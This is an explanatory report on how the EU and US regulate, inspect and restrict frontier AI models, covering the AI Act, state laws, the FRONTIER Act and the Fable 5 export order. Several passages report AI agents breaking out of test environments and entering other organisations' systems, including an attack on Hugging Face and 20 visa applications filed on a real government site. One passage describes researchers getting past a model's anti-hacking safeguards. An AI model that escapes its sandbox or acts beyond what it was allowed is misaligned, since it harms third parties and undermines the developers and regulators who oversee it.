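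Collecting a fine is easy if the company has assets in Europe. If it has none, the Commission can expect little help from American courts, which generally do not enforce foreign penalties. The Commission must then rely on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. Recalling an open-weight model also does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

### Can the EU inspect a model before release?

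The Act supervises companies in the market but does not require a licence to launch a frontier model. A provider must prepare its documents, appoint a representative and manage the risks, but it decides whether to launch and does not have to submit the model for approval first. When enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but Articles 91 to 93 do not support that as a general statement.

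In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run and expects the provider to manage systemic risks from then on. The Commission could therefore ask a company that already sells in Europe, such as OpenAI, about a model still in training, and it might try to test the model. Its authority would be much weaker over a new company that had never released anything in Europe, because the AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model or system on the market.

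The Omnibus does make the AI Office responsible for some tests before release, for high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and are built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. Outside regulated products, biometric systems such as face recognition are currently the only ones that qualify, and the rules for them do not start until December 2027. The new law's phrase "tests before such AI systems are placed on the market" refers to these high-risk systems, but could easily be misread as referring to frontier models.

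### The first requests

The AI Office first used its powers three weeks after receiving them, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in Europe, dates the requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

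Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent companies two sets of questions. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on running an outside evaluation.

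Two accidents that summer made the questions more urgent. In July an agent built on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the computers of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) explains that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

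On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many such incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That is a serious weakness in a system built on reporting, because a company threatened with a fine can disclose only what it knows and the logs it has kept.

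The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. As of early December 2026, it had announced no fines or orders against any frontier model under the Act.

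The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports just over 40 people in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

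Forty people can read ten companies' answers and question them closely, but they would struggle to test the companies' models independently several times a year as the models change. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those work, it will depend heavily on outside experts the companies choose.

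### Models that companies keep to themselves

A developer's most powerful model may be one it has not released. The Act was written mainly for products on sale, and whether it applies to other models depends on where and how the company uses them.

| Where the model is | Do the Act's rules on models apply? |
|---|---|
| On sale to European customers | Yes |
| On sale elsewhere and closed to Europeans | No |
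| Used by the company's own staff in Paris | Probably, if it has systemic risk |
| Used only in California, but essential to a service sold in Europe | Probably |
| Used only in California, with no link to Europe | Probably not |
| Under test before release | Disputed |

The middle rows depend on recital 97, which covers a company that builds a model into its own AI system and then sells the system or puts it to use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets the recital to mean that such a model counts as placed on the market unless it meets all three of these conditions: the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, its use does not affect people's rights, and it does not have systemic risk. A frontier model has systemic risk, so its maker cannot rely on the exception.

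The EU may still be unable to regulate some frontier models. The exception matters only if the rule applies, and the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use *in the Union*. A model that only engineers in San Francisco use does not meet that definition. Recitals are also a weak basis for a fine, since the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they have no binding force of their own. A company could probably keep a dangerous model away from European regulators by keeping it away from its European staff and products.

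The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models raise the harder question of whether the Act applies to testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacks. The companies can point to Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), likewise excludes models used only for research before release. The exclusion would have little effect if a company's tests were subject to the same duties as its products.

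The Commission can respond by citing Article 55, which requires providers to address risks from development. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The 2025 guidelines also support the Commission's case, because they treat later versions built from the same pre-training run as the same model. On that view, an experimental version of a model already sold in Europe is itself on the market, and the research exclusion ended when the first version went on sale. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion also does not cover testing in "real world conditions", though a company would reply that it never intended its agent to reach the real world.

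The Commission has the better case if the agents ran on models that Europeans could already buy, or on closely related models. Its case is weak if they ran on a wholly new model that the company never released. Finding European victims would also help, since the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union, and Hugging Face is an American company. This may be why one of the November questions was about which incidents had happened in Europe.

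### The Brussels effect

Most frontier developers are outside the EU, so the Act's wider influence depends on whether they change their practices worldwide. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect*. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules. If maintaining two versions of a product costs more than making one that meets the strictest rules, the company will follow those rules everywhere, even where no government requires it to. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

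Bradford's theory requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to divide by region. Frontier AI meets this last condition only in part. A company trains one model for the whole world because a second training run would be very expensive, so duties on training data, safety tests and the security of weights tend to apply everywhere. But access is easy to divide by region. A company can switch a service off for European users in minutes, and it can show a label in Madrid but not in Chicago.

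The best evidence for the effect is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security detail how providers can meet Articles 53 and 55. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among those that signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

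Signing brings limited legal benefits. A provider can use the Code to show how it complies, and the Commission considers commitments made under the Code when setting a fine. But the Omnibus confirms that a company that follows a code is not presumed to have obeyed the law. It also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone. Meta still has to meet every duty in the Act and explain to the AI Office how it does so by other means.

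It is hard to tell how much signing the Code changed the companies' practices. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so part of the Code describes what they were already doing. The Code did make it possible for a regulator to ask about some of those practices. A signatory undertakes to give the AI Office a report on the risks of each top-category model around the time of its release in Europe. Still, both companies had signed the safety chapter before their agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

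The requests about training data are stronger evidence against the effect. Publishing a summary is among the easiest duties in the Act, and it had applied to new models for a year. According to Mondaq, the companies that received these requests had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Many developers had apparently decided they could wait until someone enforced the rule.

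Companies can also respond to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its complaint was largely about privacy law, but any developer that finds the AI Act too demanding can do the same. European users then lose the product, while the company builds it as it would have anyway. This is a larger risk for the EU with frontier models than with most goods, because European businesses have few substitutes of the same quality.

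On this evidence, the Act has a moderate influence on how the leading American companies document and test their models, and little on which models they build. Its influence could grow if the Commission demanded a change that a company could make only during training, and the company chose to comply rather than leave Europe. The Commission has not yet made such a demand.

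## Who inside the United States may inspect or license a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, a company does not need permission to train a frontier model in the United States or release it to Americans. Developers voluntarily let federal officials test models before release. The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, and they require companies to disclose information but not to get approval. A bill in Congress would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model, but neither chamber has passed it.

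### Federal testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements both companies signed in 2024. The department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The five developers give the center access to powerful models so that officials can look for security risks before the public gets them, though no statute requires the developers to do so.

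On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added the intelligence agencies to this work. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only if a statute gives the president that power. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

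The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to those partners, which may come well before the public launch, though the law firm King & Spalding describes this as access before public release.

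Trump had rejected a much stronger draft, cancelling its signing ceremony on 21 May. According to The Next Web, that draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. The signed order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

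That denial gives developers limited protection. It restricts only how officials may use that one section, and they keep any power that other laws give them. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 the same month, for example, relied on export law. The executive order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an official for ignoring the denial, and the president could remove the denial unilaterally.

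### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft of the framework with leading AI companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies objected. The administration completed the framework that month, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. In mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

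Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train a model to do badly on hacking tests they had seen, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry the government. These risks don't justify hiding the review procedure. A small company planning a launch needs to know how long a review takes, who decides, and what happens after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more broadly to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can check.

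Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, arguing that refusing review is too risky for most companies. The government can cut off a model's foreign users within hours, as it did with Fable 5, so it does not need to make review compulsory. It is also a large customer, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts.

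According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order allows developers to give early access but does not require them to. A company that launched a model without a review would not break the law or owe a fine.

The reply is right on the strict meaning of a licence. But a company with many foreign customers or large government contracts faces real pressure, which is worse than a licence in one respect. Licensing laws usually give an applicant a deadline, written reasons and an appeal, but a developer gets none of these when officials privately ask it to delay a launch.

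### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to take four steps:

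1. Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. Have an internal team check that the monitoring works.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. Appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The first step includes ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

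Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. The auditors report to the company's board, so the accord gives the government no access to the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the accord's text suggests that Congress might later turn the steps into law.

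On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises could acquire some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can sue companies for deceiving the public. It has often done so over broken privacy promises, and a company that advertised an outside audit it never commissioned could face the same kind of case.

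### What federal agencies can already compel

In October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency can use these demands to require documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to order compliance if a company refuses. This is inspection in the ordinary sense, but the FTC must suspect an unfair or deceptive practice, and it usually starts investigating after something has gone wrong.

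The administration has also begun to describe incident reporting as compulsory, though its authority to require it is weaker. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

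UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the announcement named no sanction and no means of checking compliance. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which Hoefer notes are voluntary.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the Act authorized these requirements.

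### California and New York

California and New York have both enacted statutes on frontier AI. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
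| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who may sue | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

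Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. In effect, a company writes its own safety rules, and California can sue if the company breaks them or lies about them.

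Neither law lets an official test a model, enter a laboratory or delay a release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite removed that ban.

California's reporting duty also doesn't cover much of what went wrong in 2026. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither the visa applications nor the OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal injured anyone, so both probably fall outside the duty, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A year after the law passed, California is still working out how to implement it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect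 AI governance across the country and abroad.

Both laws apply to developers based outside their own states. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and does not mention its location. RAISE covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If the maker of Juniper, the imaginary San Francisco model, passed the thresholds and sold access to one bank in Manhattan, it would have to comply with both laws. A Chinese developer with customers in Los Angeles could also have duties under SB 53, though California might struggle to collect a penalty.

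Illinois has a frontier safety law too, and Utah nearly passed one. Utah's bill, HB 286, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter did not legally bind Utah's legislators, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

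### How far one state's law may reach

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden commerce between states too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the *dormant Commerce Clause*.

The Supreme Court narrowed the limit on state laws that affect business in other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to rebuild their barns or lose Californian customers. The producers argued that a state may not in practice control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected any general rule against state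 laws with that effect, because many ordinary laws change how companies behave elsewhere.

The producers also argued that the law's burden on commerce clearly exceeded its benefits to California. They lost this argument five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought the alleged burden was too small, and others thought that judges cannot weigh farmers' money against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Six justices still accepted that courts may strike down a law whose burden on commerce is clearly excessive, even if it treats local and outside companies alike.

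SB 53 looks safe under *Ross*. It treats Texan and Californian developers alike, and preparing documents costs little compared with training a frontier model. Its benefits are also easier for a judge to weigh, because a catastrophe could kill Californians. A state would have a weaker case if it regulated a model with no local connection. If New York ordered a Texan company to stop a training run in Texas before the company had sold anything in New York, the company could argue that New York was regulating conduct wholly outside its borders, which *Ross* did not approve.

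### Can the president override state laws?

Under *preemption*, federal law displaces state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute. Courts also find it where a company cannot obey both laws, where a state law obstructs what Congress wanted, or where federal rules leave no room for state ones. Each form requires a valid federal law, and Congress has passed none on frontier safety.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

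Butler is right about the order itself. A president may send lawyers to court, but judges can strike down a state law only on the basis of a statute or the Constitution. Withholding grants is a stronger tool, but Congress sets the conditions for federal money, and an agency may add only those the statute permits. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

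On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law such as Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no such power, and precedent favours EPIC. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its labelling rules displaced state law, because Congress had not authorised the agency to decide the question. A policy statement is also not legally binding, though the Justice Department could cite it in a lawsuit.

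Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The original Act dealt with uses such as screening job applicants, so Colorado's decision is weak evidence of how California would respond to a challenge to SB 53.

### The FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can settle the matter nationally, and it has shown little support for a simple ban on state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that paired new federal duties with a three-year limit on state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. They then split the draft into several bills and introduced the one on frontier safety,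 the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, covers any company in American or foreign commerce that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

| Developer, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
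| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Also give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to its records |

The Commerce Department would license these verification organisations, which must be independent of the AI industry. The models would need no licence. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

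The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would be a much clearer power to restrict a model than anything in the EU's AI Act, because it plainly covers a model that a company uses only internally. It would also take some power away from the rest of the government, since Section 8 makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another export order like the one in June would need a different justification.

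One weakness of the bill is that the department may raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If smaller training runs kept producing more capable models, as Kimi K2 Thinking's did, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. But the bill covers more incidents than SB 53 does, because it counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

### Section 9(b) and the November redraft

Section 9(b) of the July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

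California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it was in force before the federal law. The section would clearly bar states from licensing models, since it covers any outside approval required for a release. A flat ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, fits less easily into any of the three areas and might survive.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. The full text has not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The redraft would also require disclosure and audits for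 AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

Little time remains to pass either version, because unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the redraft's chances in the next Congress, but Trump could veto it.

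The technology industry wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

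Schruers's complaint is stronger against AI laws in general than against frontier safety laws. The California and New York laws apply to the same few rich companies, and a developer can use most of the same paperwork for both. A federal floor would cost those companies little more than they spend now, but it would lead to lawsuits over which law is more protective. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, for example, but another state might combine a short deadline with a narrow definition of an incident, which would make its law harder to compare.

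### Constitutional limits on inspection

Even Congress could not give inspectors unlimited access, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor who had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. But the Court made such warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't need to suspect a violation, and can instead show a judge that the visit follows a reasonable inspection plan.

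Inspectors do not need a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It refused to add hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), and the case for adding frontier AI would be weaker because it has almost no history of regulation.

*Patel* also held that a business cannot be punished for refusing a demand for its records until it has had a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. This rule could affect the FRONTIER Act, which gives verifiers access to a company's unredacted records at any time and fines companies that violate their duties. The verifiers would be private organisations, but courts can treat a private party's search as the government's own if the government required it. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a developer take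 a disputed demand to a judge before facing a fine.

Model weights and training methods are also trade secrets, which can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a company's secret data after promising confidentiality. The decision gives officials a reason to keep what they learn about a model confidential, but it does not prevent them from examining one.

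### Can the government license publication?

Training a model in a data centre is mainly conduct, and governments routinely license dangerous conduct. But publishing information is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Courts are most suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule or order that blocks speech before a court has found it unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court would not let the government stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The White House raised a similar concern about AI in June 2026, saying in a post quoted by King & Spalding that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

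Courts would almost certainly strike down a requirement to get permission before publishing a research paper about a model. Whether model weights are speech is much less certain. The nearest precedents concern encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and no final ruling followed. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but allowed more regulation of what it does when run.

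Weights fit the second case better, because people download them to run the model rather than to learn what their author thinks. But researchers also study weights to understand how models work, and many scientists publish them as part of sharing their results. A court could plausibly uphold a narrow restriction on releasing weights that would help people make weapons, while striking down a licence requirement for all open models. The case for protection is weaker still when a company keeps the weights and sells access, because a restriction then looks like ordinary regulation of a service.

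If weights are protected speech, the procedure for restricting them would matter as much as the danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required such a censor to act quickly, carry the burden of proof, and get a prompt decision from a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet these conditions only partly. The secretary must justify a provisional order at a hearing if the developer asks for one, but the bill generally bars courts from reviewing the order until it becomes final. The exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional may not help a developer who disputes only how the secretary used it.

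The same body of law applies to informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state argued that the distributors were free to ignore the notices. The Supreme Court found that, in practice, their compliance was not voluntary, and held the system unconstitutional. A developer that delayed publishing its weights after a private warning from the White House could argue that it was coerced in the same way, but it would first have to persuade a court that weights are speech, and then prove the threat without a published framework as evidence.

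## Can the United States decide who abroad may use a model or a chip?

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two best models worldwide because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the department relied on *export control*, the rules that require permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. These rules give the United States great practical power over foreigners' use of American models and of chips made with American technology, though the legal argument for that power is much stronger for chips than for models.

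The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency within the department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

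A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, received on 12 June, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users, including Americans.

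The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version, as told by former White House adviser David Sacks. He said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

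Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale, but the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the department's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the letter had not needed the interagency review that licence applications get.

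Whether Anthropic's comparison matters depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes restricting a model only if it gives an adversary something new from restricting any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order is unjustified under the first approach. It could be justified under the second, but then the department should have treated similar models the same way, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to.

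Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, letting approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

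On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that sued over the order, lists three promises Anthropic had made, which Lutnick recorded in his letter: to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them.

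Anthropic separately promised officials early access to its most capable future models, and computing power for testing them. No statute entitles the government to either. An export order that lasted less than three weeks therefore helped the government obtain something close to a right of inspection, although the June executive order had left inspection voluntary.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

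The department uses an *"is informed" letter* to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) finds nothing new in this type of letter. But a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

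Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, an export regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that is good at finding software flaws would interest those services. But the order also stopped a Canadian lawyer in Toronto from using Fable. To justify that, the government would have to argue that any foreign user might pass the benefits on to a hostile service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using military intelligence grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

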